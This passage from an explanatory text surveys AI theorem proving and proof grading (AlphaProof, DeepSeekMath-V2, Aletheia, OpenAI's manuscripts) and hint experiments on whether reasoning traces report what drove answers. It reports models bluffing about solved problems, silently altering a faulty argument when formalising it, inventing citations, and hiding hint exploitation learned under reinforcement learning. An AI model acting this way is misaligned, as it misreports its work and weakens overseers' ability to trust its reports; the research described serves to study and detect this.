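DeepMind froze AlphaProof before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and tried it on the five problems outside geometry. It solved three, including the hardest in the competition, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. The combined score of 28 points out of 42 was in the silver-medal range, one point below gold. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the solutions by the official rules.

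AlphaProof needed two to three days of training on variants for each problem it solved, while contestants have nine hours for all six problems. People also translated the five problems into Lean by hand, and after a day they had one combinatorics problem left to translate. In a side experiment, DeepMind's automatic translator correctly formalised the three problems that AlphaProof solved, so the hand translation may not have affected the score.

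Several problems required finding an answer, such as all the functions with a certain property, as well as proving it. Gemini proposed 500 answers to each problem, and AlphaProof tried to refute them, spending at most ten minutes on each. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth. Proposing so many answers was practical here because a refutation in Lean is as reliable as a proof.

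A year later, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), experimental systems from OpenAI and DeepMind each scored 35 points. OpenAI's system wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. A high contest score therefore no longer required formal proof, whose advantage is clearest when no answer key or panel of judges is available.

### From contests to open problems

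In DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes proofs in Lean and revises them in response to Lean's error messages, much like the planning loop with VAL. The model can also call AlphaProof as a tool. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Nexus on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and already stated in Lean. Nexus solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*.

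The reported cost was a few hundred dollars per problem, but most of the cost of finding the nine solutions went to failed attempts. If every attempt cost $300, the 353 attempts would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. *DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus Solves 9 Open Erdős Problems Using Formal Verification* (ypyl, 2026) reports that a basic agent that only alternated between the language model and Lean reproduced all nine. This supports the simple loop, though the test used problems that Nexus had already solved.

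Other systems start from different inputs. Axiom Math's AxiomProver received a problem in English without the answer, worked out a formula, stated the theorem in Lean and proved it, according to *Dead ends in square-free digit walks* (2026). The company had picked a problem it thought the system could solve. *LeanMarathon* (2026) began with two finished research papers on Erdős problems, whose proofs people had found with the help of AI. It formalised their seven main theorems in Lean, which took 302 lemmas and theorems. Formalising a proof is often harder than finding it in ordinary language, according to *OpenProver* (2026), whose system does both.

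Few academic groups have the computing power to use AlphaProof's approach. *NanoProof* (2026) offers an open system of the same kind, but its results fall well short of AlphaProof's because there wasn't enough computing power to make full use of the system.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro wrote proofs of several Erdős problems, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, formalised them. One of the problems turned out to have appeared on a 2012 Chinese selection test for the Olympiad. In August, OpenAI published ten results, with Lean proofs, from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. Willison (2026) adds that OpenAI did not say how many problems the model had failed to solve.

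### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it does not check whether the statement means what its author intended. Subtraction, for example, can easily give a statement an unintended meaning. The natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) include no negative numbers, so Lean defines 2 − 5 for natural numbers as 0. This makes 2 − 5 + 5 equal 5, while in ordinary arithmetic it equals 2.

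The claim that $n^2-10n+20$ is at least 0 for every natural number $n$ is false, because $n=5$ gives 25 − 50 + 20 = −5. But if the Lean version does all its arithmetic in the natural numbers, 25 − 50 becomes 0 and the result is 20. The kernel then accepts a one-line proof, since no natural number is below zero. The proof is valid, but the theorem is useless because it doesn't express the original claim. If the author declares $n$ to be an integer instead, subtraction can give negative results and Lean accepts only a disproof.

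The error can also make a true statement false. The rule $a-b+b=a$ is true in ordinary arithmetic but false for Lean's natural numbers when $b$ is larger than $a$. This kind of mistake is easier to notice because the prover fails or disproves something well known to be true.

Shortly before the 2024 Olympiad, DeepMind measured the accuracy of its automatic translator. The translator produced one Lean statement for each problem after voting among several drafts and running automatic checks, and about three Lean experts judged the result. The statements were correct for 60% of 50 Olympiad problems and 64% of 50 Putnam problems. Among the Olympiad problems, the rate was 81% for algebra and 33% for combinatorics. Newer models may well do better. Human translators also make mistakes, and Hubert and colleagues found faulty statements in two standard test sets, including some with contradictory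 assumptions, from which a prover can derive anything.

A mistranslation may make a problem easier, so faulty translations can make up a larger share of accepted proofs than of all translations. Suppose 60% of translations are right, and a prover solves 30% of these but 60% of the faulty ones. Out of 100 problems, Lean's kernel then correctly accepts 18 proofs of the intended statements and 24 proofs of other statements, so only 43% of the accepted proofs answer the original question.

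One remedy is to compare translations. During the translator's training, DeepMind had AlphaProof try to prove that a new translation was equivalent to an expert's. This works only where an expert's version exists, and new research rarely has one. Otherwise, someone has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which is still much less work than checking a proof with hundreds of lemmas.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

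On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until others can run the model.

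About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Readers can be confident that these results are true if they accept that the formal statements express them correctly, but experts still have to judge whether they are new and important. The rest have no such guarantee, and OpenAI warns that they may contain errors.

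Errors appeared within a day. A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, so OpenAI withdrew all three. It also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the errors.

Independent review has covered only small parts of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) also reported corrections to other papers whose errors had undermined their conclusions. Sutherland expects most of the results to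 be right or repairable but expects some unformalised proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones.

These reviews do not give an error rate, because the experts chose papers in their own fields and nobody has reported checking a random sample. The three withdrawals are a minimum count of the papers with mistakes, since a mistake is found only when someone reads the paper closely.

OpenAI's later claim about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, is harder still to assess. On 26 October, the company announced that its model had proved the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense, which is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists considered whether it was correct, so mathematicians outside that group could not check it.

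### A verified theorem and an unverified paper

A Lean proof can be correct and its statement faithful while the accompanying paper remains unchecked. This happened with a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Whether their solutions always stay smooth is a Millennium Prize problem. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions can break down in finite time, together with a Lean version. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

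Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they differ. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, while the Lean version needs five and so proves a weaker result. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. They conclude that the Lean proof does not show that the paper is right, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen believes that the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI has said that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

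Bastounis and colleagues give a smaller example of how such a difference can arise. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative for $x\ge-1$. The proof wrongly factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 at $x=0$, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, $(x+1)(x-1)^2$, and produced a proof that Lean accepted. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation could have concluded that the original argument was sound.

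In this set-up, the model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and nothing rewards it for keeping the original argument. If that argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by changing it. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical text is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This rules out a perfect general translator, but it gives little indication of how often translators fail on ordinary papers.

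### What a reader learns from a Lean proof

Readers can inspect a Lean proof unusually precisely. They can stop after any tactic and see exactly which facts are available and what remains to be proved. They can also trace which lemmas a theorem relies on, or delete an assumption and see where the proof fails. Of the reasoning traces in the earlier cases, only the records of A* allow this, and A* follows much simpler rules.

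The reader may still not understand why the theorem is true. Some powerful tactics finish a goal without showing the intermediate steps, and others make changes that no person would find natural. AlphaProof's reward favoured short proofs, but not clear ideas or lemmas that would help elsewhere. *Dead ends in square-free digit walks* contrasts research papers, which people write to communicate ideas, with Lean files, which have to satisfy a kernel.

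The finished file also leaves out the failed tactics and abandoned branches, so it doesn't show how the system found the proof. The proof's validity doesn't depend on that history, which would mainly interest someone studying the search.

Readers therefore turn to a written explanation, which the kernel has not checked and which may be no easier to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague tried to read one of OpenAI's papers on a favourite problem and found it unintelligible. An English translation of the Lean proof could be closer to the verified argument, but Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone would have to check the translation too.

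## DeepSeekMath-V2 and proofs graded by a language model

Lean can only check proofs written in a formal language, and mathematicians write most of theirs in ordinary language. An answer key is of little use for these proofs, because many proof problems have no final answer, and a faulty argument can still reach the right answer when there is one. A language model can instead read the whole proof and grade it. Such a grader is a learned validator, like rStar-Math's step scorer, but it also describes the problems it finds. DeepSeek used one to train DeepSeekMath-V2, which it released in November 2025.

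### Right answers without proofs

In early 2025, reasoning models were far better at finding answers than at proving them. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, starting within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried every problem four times. Two experienced judges graded each proof out of 7 points, for a maximum of 42 across the six problems.

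R1, which had scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, earned 2.0 points out of 42, partly because the problems were harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among the models released before the contest, with 10.3 points. An updated R1 from May scored 12.6. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have not.

Some of the mistakes look like side effects of training on final answers. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, correctly found that all even numbers satisfied the conditions of one problem, then put only 2 in its answer box. Models also assumed that patterns in small cases would always hold, which is often good enough when only the answer counts.

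Petrov and colleagues also tried three models as graders and gave them a marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of grading. The table shows average points out of 42.

| Writer of the proofs | Human judges | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
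| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

o3-mini and Claude 3.7 were nearly useless as graders because they gave the worst proofs about as many points as the best. A model trained to maximize either one's scores would have gained little by improving its proofs.

### Training a grader

For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a grader specifically for proofs. They collected 17,503 proof problems from mathematics contests and had an earlier DeepSeek model write solutions. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the solutions, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error.

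Reinforcement learning then taught a model to write an analysis of a proof, followed by a score. If the expert's score is $s$ and the model's is $s'$, the reward is

$$R_{\text{format}}\cdot\big(1-|s'-s|\big)$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response has the required form and 0 otherwise.

This reward ignores the content of the objections. A grader that gives a bad proof the right low score, but for a flaw it has made up, earns full marks. Shao and colleagues added a second check to prevent this. Experts rated the grader's analyses, and a further model learned from these ratings to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Its rating, $R_{\text{meta}}$, became another factor in the reward:

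$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores didn't change. So a grader can score proofs accurately and still give poor reasons. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the second checker measured it, and the grader had been rewarded in training for satisfying that checker.

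### Rewarding honest self-assessment

Shao and colleagues then trained the generator, starting from the grader's parameters. They had noticed that a generator asked to assess its own proof tended to call it correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore had the generator write a proof and then an analysis of that proof with a predicted score $s'$. Here $s$ is the grader's score for the proof, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ rates the generator's analysis of itself:

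$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot\Big(0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,R_{\text{meta}}\Big)$$

The next table gives the reward when the format is right and the analysis gets full marks from the second check.

| Grader's score for the proof | Generator claims 1 | Generator claims 0.5 | Generator claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

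The generator earns some reward for admitting that its proof failed but much more for a correct proof, so it does best if it finds and repairs flaws before it finishes. But the formula does not reward it for expressing doubt. Suppose the generator expects its proof to get a score of 1 with a probability of 60% and 0 otherwise. It then earns 0.60 on average if it claims a score of 1, 0.576 if it claims 0.5, and 0.552 if it claims 0. A self-assigned score of 1 may therefore mean only that the proof is more likely right than wrong. The score is also a prediction of the grader's opinion, which may differ from the truth.

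### Labelling harder proofs without people

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and expert labels took longer to produce. Shao and colleagues replaced them with an automatic procedure:

1. The grader writes several independent analyses of a new proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the second check runs several times, and a majority decides whether the flaw is real.
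3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no reported flaw survives, the proof gets the label 1. Any remaining proofs go to experts or out of the training set.

This procedure supplied all the new labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments but don't quantify the agreement.

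Repeated checking works well for flaws that the grader sometimes detects. If each check has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, the chance that 64 independent checks all miss it is about 0.1%. If the chance per check is 1%, they all miss it 53% of the time. If the grader can't detect the flaw at all, more checks never help, and the procedure labels the proof as correct and trains the next grader on it. The loop can therefore strengthen a weak ability to detect some kinds of error, but it can also reinforce an inability to detect others.

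### Contest results and the work behind them

For the contests, one model both wrote and graded the proofs. It began with 64 proofs of each problem and wrote 64 analyses of each proof. In every further round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight analyses, preferably ones that reported flaws, and wrote a new proof for each proof-analysis pair. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses or after 16 rounds. That allows up to 8,256 proofs per problem and, if every proof gets 64 analyses, more than half a million analyses.

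| Contest | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the last | 98.3% |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level. On the Putnam, the model scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. Unnamed mathematical experts, rather than the contests' official juries, graded the highest-scoring proof of each problem. All three contests were over before the model came out, so its training data may have included some solutions.

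According to Shao and colleagues, the proofs of all the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and for the other problems the model typically identified the real flaws. Passing all 64 checks is a strict test of whether the grader accepts correct proofs. If it objected to a correct proof 1% of the time, that proof would pass 64 independent checks only 53% of the time.

DeepSeekMath-V2 also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school contest, with no rounds of revision. This result is much weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own grader scored the proofs and DeepSeek had trained the generator to score well with earlier versions of that grader.

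### Aletheia on contest problems and open problems

Aletheia, a research system from Google DeepMind, also works in ordinary language. It has three components, all of which call a Gemini model. One writes a solution, another checks it, and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the system reaches a limit. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found that when the model read the finished solution separately from its earlier trace, it recognised mistakes it had previously overlooked. They suggest that training may have taught the model to bluff, or that a long trace makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

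Aletheia scored 93% on 30 Olympiad-level problems, and 96% on the 29 for which it returned a solution. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the questions, and over 82% of its answers were right. Human experts graded both tests. Feng and colleagues expect many researchers to prefer a system that often returns no answer but is usually right when it does answer.

The checker was far less reliable on open problems. In December 2025, DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open, and the checker passed 212 answers. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how people graded those answers.

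| Human verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Valid, but for a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Valid for the intended problem | 13 |
| Unclear | 12 |

Among the 200 answers with a clear verdict, 68.5% were flawed. Nine of the 13 useful answers were to problems already solved in the literature, and the other four seem to be new.

Most of the contrast with the contest results is to be expected from a checker that makes mistakes, because right answers are much rarer on open problems. Revision adds to the risk because each new version gives the checker another chance to pass a wrong answer. If a checker passes 5% of wrong answers, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent wrong attempts.

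Human graders don't always agree either. Five mathematicians read Aletheia's first solution to one of the four new results, and four accepted it. The fifth rejected it because a key step relied on "standard comparison theorems" without giving details, and an internal debate did not settle the disagreement. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's proofs in *First Proof*, a test of ten lemmas from mathematicians' current research. Expert reviewers judged that about five of the proofs by an internal OpenAI model were correct.

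Joseph Myers, one of the two mathematicians who marked AlphaProof's Olympiad solutions, commented on the Erdős results in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a record of discussions among Lean users. He thinks having models formalise their own work could help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 valid ones, but that this could not show which of the valid ones were interesting. Feng and colleagues add that Lean covers only a tiny part of the research literature, which limits the results a formal proof can build on.

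An ordinary-language proof can cite any published result, so the grader also has to check any citations. Aletheia's model invented papers when it had no web search. After it was given search and trained to use it, it more often cited a real paper for a theorem that the paper does not contain.

### The unit distance proof

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model settled a much better-known question of Erdős's, which asks how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Fine square grids give many such pairs. On a grid with spacing 1/5, the step (3/5, 4/5) has length 1 because 9 + 16 = 25, and each point away from the edge has 12 neighbours at distance 1. With spacing 1/65, each such point has 36. But finer grids need more points, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than $n$. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement gives substantially more.

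The model proved him wrong. As OpenAI (2026) announced, there is a fixed $\delta>0$ such that, for infinitely many $n$, some arrangement has at least

$$n^{1+\delta}$$

pairs at distance 1. The proof replaces the number system behind the square grid with a sequence of ever larger ones. In these, the number of points and the number of steps of length 1 both grow exponentially, so the number of steps keeps up with a fixed power of the number of points.

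Mathematicians checked the proof by reading it. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version that is a few pages long. Two OpenAI researchers had asked Daniel Litt, one of the nine coauthors, to check the original because he knew the number theory it uses, and he was soon convinced. Thomas Bloom calls the original proof completely valid. Victor Wang notes that the short final argument was easier to check, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one in detail.

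The simplified proof gives a $\delta$ of about $6\times10^{-38}$. Will Sawin, another of the nine, has since shown that $\delta$ can be 0.014. Quanta Magazine reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on the model's result within weeks.

One correct proof does not show how often the model is wrong. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems but did not report in its announcement how many of the proofs were wrong. Melanie Matchett Wood, also among the nine, warns that it will often be easier for a model to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

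Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model reasons as a human would, and that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". OpenAI released a chain-of-thought summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model, although Bubeck described it as the chain of thought. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people used Codex to improve the presentation of the proof.

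The editing doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, but it limits what readers can infer about how the model found it. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, observes that the model spends most of the trace trying to build a counterexample, and takes this as a sign of good intuition or a preference for constructions. If he read the edited version, the editors' choices could have affected how much of the trace was about counterexamples.

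### Errors that generator and grader share

A grader is least useful when it accepts the same false steps as the generator. The 2025 Olympiad grades offer some evidence that this happens. Relative to the human judges, o4-mini gave proofs by OpenAI models 41.3% more points than other proofs. It gave its own proofs nearly twice as many points as the judges did, but its grades for the updated R1's proofs were close to theirs.

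This may mean that related models make the same mistakes, or only that they give higher scores to a familiar style of writing. The pattern also did not hold for every grader. Claude 3.7 gave OpenAI's models 8.1% more points than others, and o3-mini gave them 3.7% fewer. Both graded every model so leniently that a preference for related models would hardly have mattered.

A generator and a grader can share errors because they read the same text or had the same training. Developers can easily remove the first cause by hiding the generator's trace from the grader, as Aletheia does. *QED* (2026), an open system for research problems, separated the generator from the grader after a shared context had led to circular reasoning. Its grader, running on GPT-5.5, accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts in the relevant fields upheld all 17.

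That is a much better record than Aletheia's on the Erdős problems, but the problems and models differ, so the separation may not explain it. The sample is also small. Even if 16% of accepted proofs were wrong, 17 accepted proofs would all be correct about 5% of the time. And since the figure covers only accepted proofs, it does not show how many correct proofs the grader rejected. GPT-4 made that kind of error in Mystery Blocksworld, where it rejected nearly all valid plans.

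Hiding the trace from the grader does not address the training it shares with the generator. In DeepSeekMath-V2's contest search, the two had identical parameters, and the generator had learned to write what earlier graders accepted. The experts' marks show that this did not ruin the contest proofs, but they do not measure how many more errors an unrelated grader would have caught on problems where correct proofs are rare.

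### Objections and scores

An objection such as "the second case assumes that $n$ is even" points to a place in the proof, so a reader can check whether it is right, which a score of 0 alone does not allow. Shao and colleagues made use of this during labelling by showing annotators several machine-written analyses of each proof. They found that judging a reported flaw is easier than finding one, which is plausible, but they did not measure how much time the analyses saved or whether the annotators made fewer mistakes.

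The grader's written analysis is less helpful when the grader approves a proof. It then goes through the main steps and calls each one correct, so a reader who wants to confirm this still has to check the whole proof. The analysis may even mislead readers, since people in Palod and colleagues' experiment accepted wrong answers more often when they saw a trace. Nobody has yet tested whether a favourable analysis of a faulty proof has the same effect.

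It is also uncertain how much the grader's objections help the generator. DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs of problems from the 2024 Olympiad shortlist scored higher as the number of revisions rose from zero to seven, but the scores came from its own grader. There was no comparison run in which the generator received only a score or tried again without feedback.

Shao and colleagues call an analysis faithful if the flaws it reports are real. The second check can establish that the flaws are real, but not that they led the grader to its score, because the grader could have judged the proof weak first and found the flaws afterward. A real flaw is useful to someone correcting the proof either way, but predicting which proofs the grader will wrongly accept requires knowing what the score depends on.

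## Hint experiments on whether traces report what drove the answer

A reasoning trace can contain a sound derivation that had no part in producing the answer. Researchers often assume that the derivation did produce it. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way to make models interpretable. To test this assumption, experimenters need to know what drove the answer, so they plant the cause themselves.

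### Planting a hint and counting mentions

The best-known such experiment is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to one of the options, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the answer changes to B, the experimenters assume that the hint caused the switch and check whether the trace mentions the hint. The score is the share of switches where the trace mentions it. Questions without a switch don't count, because the hint may not have affected the answer.

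Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. With the hint, 21 answers change to the hinted option, and eight of those traces mention the hint, so the raw score is 8/21, or 38%. Some of these answers might have changed anyway. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models changed 1–5% of their answers without any hint. If three answers in 100 change by chance and spread evenly over the other options, about one lands on the hinted option. Excluding that answer, which the hint didn't influence, gives a corrected score of 8/20, or 40%.

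The correction matters more for weak hints because they change fewer answers. If only three answers move to the hinted option and one of their traces mentions the hint, removing one switch that happened by chance raises the score from 33% to 50%.

### Rates by model and hint

Anthropic used six types of hint on questions from GPQA and MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and R1 39%.

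Chua and Evans ran a similar test on three reasoning models. Under their strict rule, a response had to say that the hint affected the choice, and repeating the hint's text was not enough. The table gives the percentage of switches that met this rule.

| Hint | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
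| A black square that marks the right answer in earlier examples | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| A long argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| An answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

When the user objected by asking "Are you sure?", the models rarely or never mentioned that the objection had influenced them. Overall, the reasoning models still acknowledged influences much more often than ordinary models such as DeepSeek-V3, which acknowledged the professor's influence only 7% of the time.

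Young repeated Anthropic's design on 12 open models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the traces from 10,276 switches, marking 69.7% as acknowledging the hint. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with Qwen3.5-27B at 68.3%. Model size explained very little of the variation.

Young also scored the same traces with a second procedure. It accepted any trace that matched a list of telltale phrases and sent the rest to three language models for a vote.

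| Hint | Acknowledged, Sonnet 4 as judge (%) | Acknowledged, phrases and vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer that the automatic grader expects | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Almost every trace mentioned the professor, but Sonnet 4 classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. A trace can mention the opinion, appear to disregard it, and still end with the professor's answer. Whether such a trace counts as faithful depends on the scoring rule, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare.

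R1, for example, acknowledged hints at a rate of 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgment and updates to the model may explain the difference. Young's scores also omit the correction for chance switches. The omission matters most for the hint about an earlier answer, which changed only 11% of answers. If 5% of answers changed by chance, the corrected rate for that hint would be about 42% instead of 35.5%.

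Users who see only the final answer learn much less about what drove it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined cases where a model followed a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of these cases, in both the trace and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its traces but in none of its 819 answers. These counts are rough because the word lists included common terms such as "source" and "pattern" and would not match a paraphrase of the hint.

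### Why checking answers does not reward disclosure

A validator that checks only answers gives the same reward whether the model reports using a hint or hides it. Suppose the hint is a professor's opinion that points to the right option, and two responses in a GRPO group choose that option. In one trace, the model says it relied on the professor's opinion, while in the other it invents an argument from the facts. Both answers earn 1, so training makes both traces more probable. If the hint points to a wrong option and both responses choose it, both earn 0, and training again treats the two traces alike.

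Training on answers could still encourage disclosure indirectly. Chua and Evans suggest that a model may answer more questions correctly if it writes out and weighs the relevant evidence, including a professor's opinion. This fits the higher disclosure rates of reasoning models, but the model benefits only if the hint is worth discussing. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful traces.

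When Anthropic trained models further with outcome rewards, faithfulness improved modestly and then levelled off, according to Young. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints to earn rewards, their traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. A model can therefore become very good at satisfying a flawed checker without revealing this in its trace.

A validator that reads the trace can make traces less likely to report what drove the answer. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of responses to the same question, one that acknowledged the hint and one that did not, and it strongly preferred those that did not. To a reader who doesn't know that the answer switched, a confident false argument can look better than a trace that abandons its own conclusion for one suggested by a professor. This preference may explain why ordinary models scored so low, since developers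 commonly train them with reward models that read the whole response. The evidence is indirect because GPT-4o stood in for the reward models that developers actually used.

### What a missing hint means

A trace cannot list everything that influenced an answer, so leaving out a hint need not make the trace false. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse incomplete traces with unfaithful ones. Many traces that failed the hint test, over half in some models, were rated faithful by other measures. Traces also mentioned hints much more often when models had larger computation budgets. But lack of room is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the unfaithful traces in Anthropic's experiments were longer than the faithful ones.

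In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied traces that leave out the hint. They chose 40 questions on which the hint, a professor's opinion, often changed the answer of a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. For each question, they took a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first part of this trace, and sampled 100 continuations.

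The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the trace was included. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted traces.

These traces did drive the answers, since they had much the same effect without the hint. This counts against the view that such traces are decoration written after the model has settled on an answer. But the traces did not report why the argument favoured one option. A reader could find the argument's weak points and still have no way to learn about the professor. This omission limits Zaman and Srivastava's defence, because the missing information was what a reader would most want to know.

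Models also write misleading traces without planted hints, though less often. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), human reviewers confirmed that R1 reached its answer through a plainly illogical step without acknowledging it on two of 172 questions, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode did so on five of 114. In separate sessions, each model labelled a step in all of its own faulty responses as illogical. The paper suggests that the models were aware of the errors, but the labels are weak evidence of awareness because the models also flagged questions where reviewers had confirmed no such error (34 for R1 and 47 for Claude).

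Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier to predict from the models' hidden states whether a trace was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect trace, it ranked the correct one higher 95% of the time, compared with 59% for a classifier that used surface features of the text. The models' stated confidence was nearly the same for correct traces (4.87 out of 5) and incorrect ones (4.55).

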